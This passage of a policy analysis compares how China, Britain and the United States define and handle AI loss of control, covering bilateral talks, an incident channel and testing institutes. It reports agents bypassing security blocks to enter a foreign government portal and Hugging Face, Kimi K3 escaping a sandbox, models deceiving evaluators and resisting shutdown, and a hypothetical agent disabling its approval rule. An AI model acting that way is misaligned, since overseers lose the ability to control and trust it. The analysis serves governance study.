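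Graylin sees WAICO mainly as a way to provide infrastructure and skills to developing countries. Xi's offers at the conference support this view. They included 5,000 training places over five years and cooperation centres with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China considers WAICO a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies. She thinks it may attract countries that cannot afford the best American models and don't want to follow rules they didn't help write, but she wants to see a wider range of members before she believes it is gaining support.

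Developing countries' priorities may keep loss of control low on WAICO's agenda, whatever China wants. Organisers of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva ten days before the signing, received more than 1,500 submissions. According to Graylin, most non-government groups put safety first, while governments prioritised building capacity. Governments of countries with few computers to run AI on will understandably seek more computing power before they turn to the risk of AI takeover.

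WAICO could still take up loss of control. At least three of its founders, China, Brazil and Indonesia, have already accepted wording on control and alignment by signing the Bletchley Declaration. Graylin thinks Western countries should seek observer status and join technical work on evaluation standards instead of boycotting the organisation. He suspects that China intends WAICO to compete with the UN, but finds that WAICO's programme largely complements what the UN is planning. WAICO's first substantial work programme will be better evidence of its interest in safety than the opening speeches.

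### Geneva and Lima

The talks between the Chinese and US governments are the only forum limited to the two countries with the most advanced AI. *世界周刊丨中美AI "拐点"？* (China Central Television, 2026) traces them to Xi and Biden's 2023 meeting near San Francisco, after which the two sides agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. Officials held the first session in Geneva on May 14, 2024, and discussed AI's risks and global governance.

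The two sides issued no joint text after the talks. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on technology. Both complaints have persisted since.

That November in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The nuclear understanding is the two countries' clearest on human control because it covers one specific decision. It was also fairly easy to reach, since neither president would have wanted to hand that decision to AI.

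But the Lima understanding deals with a different problem from TC260's framework. A government could break the understanding by connecting an AI system to its missiles, even if the system never deceived or resisted anyone. It could also keep to the understanding while a laboratory in the country lost control of a model.

Even in the military case, leaving the decision to a person is only a partial safeguard. China Central Television retells a CNN report from September 2026 about an American patrol at sea. A chatbot used by an intelligence analyst had misidentified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. American forces were preparing to intercept and board the ship when an officer rechecked the intelligence report and discovered that AI had helped to write it. People were in charge throughout, but they nearly made a serious mistake because they relied on the chatbot's output. A promise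 of human control over nuclear weapons would be stronger if it also covered the information given to the person who decides.

### What the September 2026 talks produced

When Trump visited China in May 2026, the two governments agreed in principle to resume talks on AI. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The proposal did not include export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

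Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this round of talks the two countries' "first dialogue" on AI within their economic and trade consultations. The venue matters because a treasury secretary and trade officials meet often and can get quick answers from their leaders, which the Geneva delegations could not always do. But these officials bargain over tariffs and soybeans too, so either side could delay safety talks to win trade concessions. They also need someone to explain why a model that hides its abilities in a test is a different problem from a stolen password.

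Xi used the human-control wording at the White House on September 24. According to the Chinese account described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), he told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, while keeping it always under human control. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Trump resisted new curbs on the technology.

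Two days later, the governments announced their agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article carried by ChinaTechNews, quotes both versions. They are nearly identical, but the Chinese version announces an "AI Dialogue" with its next exchange "in November", while the White House version announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with its next exchange "by November". Both promise a communication channel for incidents. The agreed passages include neither Xi's phrase about human control nor *shikong*. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) likewise describes only talks on risks and benefits and a channel for "AI-related incidents".

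Trump calls AI in general "super intelligence", and on September 29 he ordered the American government to use the term. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed on it. The Chinese text, however, kept "AI". Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but under Trump's usage, a chatbot leaking a customer's address would count as a super intelligence (SI) incident. An official who knows only the researchers' meaning might think the two countries had set up a line for reporting an AI takeover.

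### Which incidents would count?

Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents are serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. Some American commentators have compared it to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. That comparison makes the gap look smaller than it is, because the hotline's users knew a missile launch when they saw one. Here are three cases that the new channel might have to deal with:

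1. **An agent enters a foreign government's system.** In June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was collecting health data met a security block and then found its own way into an Australian government portal. This is the strongest candidate, since the damage crosses a border and nobody ordered it.
2. **Criminals use an American or Chinese model to attack a hospital.** This would be serious enough to report, but it is misuse. The model did what its users wanted.
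3. **A model in a laboratory disables its shutdown script.** No outsider is harmed, and the company fixes the problem the same day. This is the most informative of the three about loss of control and probably the least likely to reach the other government, because a report would reveal what the laboratory is building.

The Australian case also shows how slow a warning can be. According to China Central Television, OpenAI noticed the intrusion only when it reviewed its records in August, and it told Australia by email on September 10. A government cannot warn another about an incident that its own companies have not found or reported. The channel would work much better if both countries required developers to report such incidents at home within days, but TC260 only encourages incident reporting.

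By early October, Kevin Rudd, the global head of the Asia Society and a former Australian prime minister, understood that the channel was already running. In November, Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish, and public statements had not explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Both accounts could be right if officials can contact each other but have not settled the rules.

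Experts largely agreed on the summit's overall value. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that it produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the smaller steps worthwhile. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on regular contact between officials as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders.

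Chinese state media presented the dialogue mainly as protection against misuse. China Economic Net's commentary *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) lists false information, privacy leaks, algorithmic discrimination and malicious misuse among the spreading risks of AI. It proposes four subjects for the talks: limits on how people use AI, safe and controllable systems, the prevention of malicious risks, and the handling of sudden dangers. It ends with the principle that AI should be "controlled by people and serve people" (受控于人、服务于人). The second and fourth subjects could include runaway agents, but negotiators could discuss both subjects without mentioning such agents.

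### From New York to Shenzhen

Bessent came closer to the technical problem in a speech on November 10. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), another article carried by ChinaTechNews, reports that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

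Testing before release is the most promising item on that list. China does not yet require developers to test for loss of control, so an exchange of methods could influence its rules while officials are still writing them. It is also a modest request, because the two governments could share methods without revealing results. For example, an American tester might explain how to disguise a test as routine work, and a Chinese tester could then use the same method on a Chinese model.

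Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) gives the official Chinese account. Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Trump named "super intelligence", energy and farm products as areas for more cooperation. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

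Trump and Xi approached regulation very differently. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned it could hamper innovation. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they nevertheless agreed to set up "minimum guardrails", and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it. The official Chinese account does not mention this agreement, and it would be unwise to draw strong conclusions from the phrase until one of the governments explains it.

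The next day, Bessent announced an agreement on military AI and called it one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. He described it in three ways, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
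- No major military operation should be "launched without a human being involved".

These are different commitments. Suppose a commander orders an attack with 200 drones, and the drones then choose their own targets. This meets the third version, because a human was involved in launching the operation. It may break the first, because choosing a target is also a military decision. Whether it breaks the second depends on whether each strike counts as "major". "Involved" is a weak word, since it could mean that a person decides, can object, or only watches a screen.

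The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention the military agreement, while Bessent, at least in the remarks AsiaOne quotes, spoke of human control only over military decisions. So each government publicised a different kind of human control. More than a week later, neither had explained how the military agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

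### Is loss of control common ground?

After a conference in Shanghai in July, Graylin thought Chinese officials were unlikely to take up proposals about loss of control. He thought they would respond better to joint work against people who use AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons. He based this view on conversations at the conference, where he found that loss of control was largely absent from the priorities of Chinese AI companies and regulators, though some safety institutions were giving it more attention.

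Others writing about the same conference were more hopeful. In the same Asia Society report, Paul Triolo calls Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking and repeats a leading safety researcher's joke that they "could have been written by me". He thinks the usual Chinese meaning of *anquan*, which has been closer to public order and social stability, is beginning to change. He also points out that testers in both countries face similar technical problems and would benefit from common methods.

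Kristy Loke, a researcher on China's AI governance, argues that the two countries face similar risks and have the most to lose from them. She reads Xi's two kinds of risk as "internal" and "external" to AI systems, and sees an overlap with Western concerns about misalignment and misuse. The overlap with misalignment is more convincing than the overlap with misuse, because TC260 places misuse in neither of the two classes that Xi named.

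Loke's other example is more persuasive. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, defenders turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, after an American one refused to help with cyber defence. A company in one country may well need a model from the other to deal with an escaped AI system, regardless of relations between the two governments.

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group also believes AI safety may be one of the few subjects on which American and Chinese interests are starting to overlap. She thinks China cannot lead on AI internationally unless it engages with concerns that other countries share. That would give China a reason to engage even if Rebecca Arcesati is right to doubt that its leaders are worried about alignment. A government that discusses a danger for the sake of its reputation still has to send people who understand it, and may make commitments that it finds hard to abandon.

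Events since July partly support both sides. The September agreement fits Graylin's forecast because it refers to risks and incidents in general and does not single out AI that escapes control. But after he wrote, TC260 published its account of models that deceive evaluators, and Bessent put pre-release testing on the agenda. Triolo and Loke expected openings of this kind.

Joint action against malicious actors also looks harder than it did in the summer, because each government suspects the other of being one. In November, Bessent defended the American lead as protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Two months earlier, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had named two American models as cyber threats. The two countries could still work together against terrorists who want a pathogen, because both fear them. To work together against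 cyberattacks, which are much more common, they would first have to agree on who the attackers are.

Open models are another difficulty. If the United States asks China to stop criminals from misusing AI, sooner or later it will ask for limits on powerful models that anyone can download. Xi has made openness central to China's offer to developing countries, so agreeing would be a major concession.

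One advantage of discussing loss of control is that no country has to accept blame. In the China Central Television programme, Hinton says that no country wants AI to take over. He compares the risk to that of nuclear war in the 1950s, when the United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate because neither wanted such a war. Countries that share this interest may still race each other, however. A government that believes its own laboratories are careful and its rival's are reckless may conclude that staying ahead is safest, which is close to what Bessent argued.

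Distrust could derail talks on either subject. The Chinese experts and companies Graylin met were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its promises. Several of them argued that American chip restrictions make AI less safe, because companies short of computing power test less thoroughly. The argument has some merit, since thorough tests of a capable agent can be expensive. But an American negotiator who hears it will suspect that a discussion about safety has become a request for chips. The same companies also told Graylin that they found China's existing rules burdensome.

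Graylin's practical suggestions are more useful to the debate than his forecast, because they do not require the two governments to agree on what they fear. One is an international standard for safety evaluations, modelled on the work of the UN's nuclear agency. Several people in Shanghai supported this standard without his prompting. Another suggestion, from a session on advanced AI, is modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies accepted rules for avoiding collisions while remaining enemies. An equivalent for AI would include a shared list of incident types, a common reporting form and thresholds for deciding which incidents are urgent.

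The September channel needs all three. Officials could fill in such a form without using the words "loss of control" or *shikong*. Its questions might cover whether a person ordered the action, whether the system tried to hide it, whether the operator was able to stop it, and whether any copies were still running. The answers would differ for an agent that crashed, a hacker's tool and a model that had escaped its developers, so the two governments could tell these cases apart even if they never agreed on a definition.

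## How the Chinese wording compares with British and American mandates

Britain and the United States set up government AI safety institutes in November 2023, ten months before TC260 published its first framework. Both institutes have since changed their names and some of their work. Their mandates are the nearest counterparts to the Chinese texts, but the comparison is imperfect because a mandate defines an organisation's own work, while TC260's framework is guidance on what others should watch for.

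### The British institute

Loss of control was part of the British mandate from the start. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists it last of four priorities for early testing, after capabilities useful to criminals, effects on society, and the strength of safeguards. It describes the danger that "human overseers" may lose the ability to constrain a system effectively. Testers were to look for the ability to deceive operators, replicate autonomously and adapt to human attempts to intervene. They might also track how far people could use AI to build more powerful AI.

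Someone can design a test for each of these. Self-awareness, which TC260 put in its takeover scenario ten months later, is not among them.

According to the same paper, the institute is "not a regulator", will not certify any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for decisions to release one.

In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and strengthened its focus on national security, according to the trade association techUK (2025). The change would barely show in Chinese, since *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". The institute continued to address loss of control after the renaming. Alignment and control were one of three priorities in its research agenda of May 2025, and its *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* lists "the possibility of developers losing control of highly intelligent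 AI systems" alongside misuse.

By November 2026 the institute belonged to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Its mission is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", a phrase that does not mention control. The detail is in the research programme, where the AI Security Institute gives seven examples of its work. Three of them bear directly on this risk:

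- **Alignment:** how reliably systems behave as people intend.
- **Control:** how to oversee systems "even if they are somewhat misaligned".
- **Autonomy:** whether systems can do their own AI research, copy themselves, manipulate people and evade "attempts to control them".

The British government has been reluctant to define AI loss of control. In February 2026 a parliamentary question asked how the science department defined the term and whether other departments shared the definition. The minister's written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), said that many experts take the possibility seriously and described the institute's research, but gave no definition. Li Qiang had also found no Chinese definition specific to AI.

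In its most recent statement, a letter of November 29 to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, the institute wrote that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", while remaining "highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute also reported finding no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

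This is close to the preface of TC260's 2026 framework, which warns that the speed and direction of AI progress may exceed what people can foresee and control. TC260 makes the stronger claim about recursive self-improvement. It says AI has already shown a self-accelerating trend, while the institute wrote that self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer". Both could be right, since TC260 does not claim that humans are no longer involved.

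*AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, and that by February the doubling time had fallen to under five months. These figures measure hacking skill rather than self-improvement, but readers can check them against the next model.

### The American centre

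The American body has moved much further from its origins. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* summarises the original mandate of the US AI Safety Institute as best practice, guidance on responsible innovation, and benchmarks for assessing risk. A mandate this broad could include loss of control or leave it out.

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to its parent agency, NIST. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), probably because of a September 2026 order for departments to replace "AI" with "SI", which Giella (2026) describes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. An "SI agent" in the centre's documents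 is therefore an ordinary AI agent.

The current American mandate does not mention loss of control. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre tests for capabilities that may threaten national security and concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also looks for "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems. The surrounding text is about backdoors and foreign influence, so the phrase refers to deception by another government rather than by the model itself.

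Much of the rest concerns competition. The centre is tasked with guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and helping to secure American dominance of international standards. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre, which cover adoption at home and abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection from adversaries, but not AI escaping its operators' control.

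But a risk can become "demonstrable" later. After agents broke out of evaluations in the summer, the centre did write about the subject, in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October. The document defines an "SI control incident" as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether those exist to limit the task or to ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action.

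The definition is more precise than anything in TC260's framework or the British mandate. It comes with ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The practices include checking that monitoring still works, shutting down undesired activity, verifying containment before an agent resumes, and notifying the government.

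### Point by point

| | TC260's framework (2026) | CnAISDA | British institute | American centre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Definition of the danger | Models break rules, take permissions, deceive evaluators or refuse instructions; AI may break away from human control | None; the Paris text refers to catastrophic or existential dangers | Overseers can no longer effectively constrain a system | None in the mandate; "control incident" in the October practices |
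| Self-awareness | In the 2024 and 2025 scenarios, but not in the 2026 item on models' behaviour | In one speech at the launch | Not among the abilities to test | Not part of the definition |
| Present or future | Behaviour already seen in tests; escape from control still only possible | Future, with a call for early warning | A possible risk in 2023, "a lot closer" to self-improving AI in 2026 | Present, as a type of incident |
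| Place among other risks | One of several model safety risks, and again among effects on society | Within the third of six proposals | Fourth of four early priorities; three of seven current research examples | Absent from the named priorities |
| Who must act | Developers, service providers, users and regulators | Governments and scientists | The institute tests, and developers decide on release | Organisations training or evaluating agents |
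| Tests before release | No | No, though some members test models | Yes, with the developer's agreement | Yes, with the developer's agreement |
| Legal force | Guidance that could feed into a compulsory standard | None | None | None |

Some of these rows compare wording and others compare institutions, and the two are easy to confuse. TC260 is a committee that writes guidance, so it has no laboratory, and CnAISDA's job is to represent China abroad. It would be unfair to fault either for not doing what the British institute does.

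A fairer comparison is with Chinese bodies whose work resembles that of the British one. The Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest because it tests models for deception and self-replication, but its published results cover models that were already available. CAICT runs a large benchmark and has announced a frontier category. Neither body has a published mandate to examine leading models before release and advise the government on them.

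### Accidents, attacks and disobedience

The most important difference of wording is whether a hijacked or broken system counts. Suppose an AI agent manages deliveries for a haulage company, and one morning 40 lorries fail to arrive. There are at least three possible explanations:

1. The agent crashed, and the drivers received no instructions.
2. A thief hid a command in an email, and the agent sent the lorries to the thief's warehouse.
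3. The agent had a target for punctuality, so it cancelled the late deliveries and switched off the rule that a manager must approve cancellations.

The Chinese word *shikong* can describe all three cases. The May 2026 guidelines on agents list "operational loss of control" among security risks, a phrase that best fits the first two. TC260's item on models' behaviour fits the third. Under the American definition, only the third is a control incident, because the first involves no action and an attacker directed the second. The 2023 British description fits none of them if the company can quickly switch the agent off.

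Each explanation calls for a different remedy. A crash requires a repair, a theft requires the police and better email filtering, and the third case requires changes to the agent's training or permissions. If a Chinese official reported ten cases of *shikong* and an American official reported ten control incidents, they could be describing almost entirely different problems.

The example also shows how the British and American wordings differ. If an agent bypasses a required approval but is back under control a minute later, it has caused a control incident under the American wording, provided the action was significant, but it has not escaped its overseers under the British wording. Bengio and colleagues set a higher threshold than either, requiring that regaining control be impossible or enormously costly.

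### Access without power

The largest institutional difference is early access to models. The British institute tests leading models before release, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* describes similar American work. A tester who finds that a model hides its abilities can tell the developer in time to retrain it.

In both countries this depends on companies' goodwill. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British institute. If the report is right, a company can avoid the institute's testing by not sharing its model.

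China may require testing for loss of control sooner, at least for agents sold to the public, because its standard is due at the end of 2027. Britain's position is looser. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary" and wanted machines that leave human beings "in charge". That goal is about as specific as Xi's call for AI to remain a trusted tool.

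The speech also gave the institute a significant role in shaping technical standards, similar to TC260's work. If the institute's test methods become standards, other countries could adopt them without having to agree with Britain about what loss of control means.

### Kimi K3 and the value of a testing body

Testing can find actual cases of the behaviour a written warning describes, such as when Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped from a sandbox. Some accounts say the escape happened at the British institute, but The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) attributes the finding to Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity firm. The institute had developed the test environment.

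Testers use such a sandbox to see whether a model can solve a problem without outside information (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Chinese Startup Moonshot's AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*, 2026). The risk consultancy RANE (2026) reports that Kimi K3 got out by exploiting a network misconfiguration in the institute's software.

How much this reveals about the model depends on whether it had clear instructions to stay inside. A tendency to override its operators would be much harder to fix than a network setting.

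The institute did test Kimi K3 itself, for a different purpose. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured how well the model could attack computers when someone asked it to. The British and American testers used two main exercises:

| Exercise | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, an earlier Chinese open model | Most cyber-capable American models |
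| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 41 tasks on turning known browser flaws into working attacks | Score of 32%; full control of the target in none | Score of 24% | Full control in 20 of 41 on average |
| Simulated company network with a 32-step attack path | Step 17 on average | Step 11 on average | Step 28.5 on average |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. They concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. A real company would be harder to attack, because the simulation had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route to the end.

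These exercises address only capability, one of the three conditions that Bengio and colleagues set for active loss of control. A model that follows orders to break into a network has not escaped anyone's control. The sandbox escape is some evidence of propensity, but it is a single case with a misconfigured network. Together, the results show that Kimi K3 left a test environment, for whatever reason, and was moderately good at the skills it would need outside one.

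Timing limited what the joint assessment could achieve. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to make the weights downloadable by July 27. The testers published on July 23, which gave network defenders a few days' warning, and neither government could make Moonshot wait.

Testing can itself produce the runaway behaviour that the British institute was set up to study. Between July 25 and 28, during a separate evaluation with safety filters switched off, agents the institute was testing acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. The institute counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action across 122 attempts at two challenges, according to its incident report, quoted in Willison (2026). The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no real harm.

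The British institute published the dates and the number of attempts, and admitted that its own evaluation was the source. TC260's box on similar behaviour, published the following month, has no such details, so a Chinese engineer who wanted to prevent a repeat would learn more from the British report.

Chinese developers may hesitate to rely on Western test results, however. The American centre's mandate includes testing for safety, assessing "adversary" systems and pursuing American dominance in standards. Moonshot could see even an accurate low score from such a body as an attempt to promote its competitors.

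### Does China ignore the risk?

The texts do not support this claim. TC260 has included AI escaping human control in every version of its framework since 2024, and in 2026 it described models that resist shutdown and deceive evaluators. Xi has also named the risk in public. The American centre's mandate leaves the danger out, but it would also be unfair to conclude from that document alone that the United States takes it less seriously than China, given the October practices and the amount of testing that American companies do.

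The security services are a better example for the sceptics. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic intelligence agency MI5, described "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control" as a potential future risk, according to the House of Lords Library. Eleven months later, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article that was mostly about hostile people and governments.

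The weaker claim, that China writes about the risk but does little about it, is partly true. Chinese regulators spend most of their effort on content, and no Chinese rule yet requires developers to test whether an agent obeys a stop command. The British institute and the American centre cannot require that test either. By comparison, though, China lacks a state body that has early access to leading models and regularly publishes its findings.

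### Do Chinese and Western bodies mean the same thing?

The Chinese, British and American wordings overlap on one cluster of behaviour. The British list of 2023 and TC260's item of 2026 both include models that deceive the people checking them, and the American definition covers agents that get around an operator's security measures. Engineers from all three countries could agree on a test for any of these behaviours, and would probably argue more about the scoring than about the concept.

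The claim fails outside that cluster, partly because there is no single Western meaning for the Chinese term to match. The British mandate includes self-replication, which TC260 dropped from its 2026 item on models' behaviour. Chinese usage includes hijacked agents, which the American definition excludes, and malicious people obtaining weapons knowledge, which the British paper treats as misuse.

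The bodies also differ on whose control they mean. The American definition refers to the operator's control. The operator sets the limits, and an incident occurs when an agent breaks them without being told to. If a company orders its agent to flood a social network with false stories about a rival and the agent complies, no control incident has occurred, even if the company has broken other laws. The British wording, which refers to "human overseers", suggests the same.

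Chinese policy also applies an older, political test of whether AI is *kekong* ("controllable"). An agent that obeys its owner perfectly can still fail this test, which is the one that already has binding rules in China.
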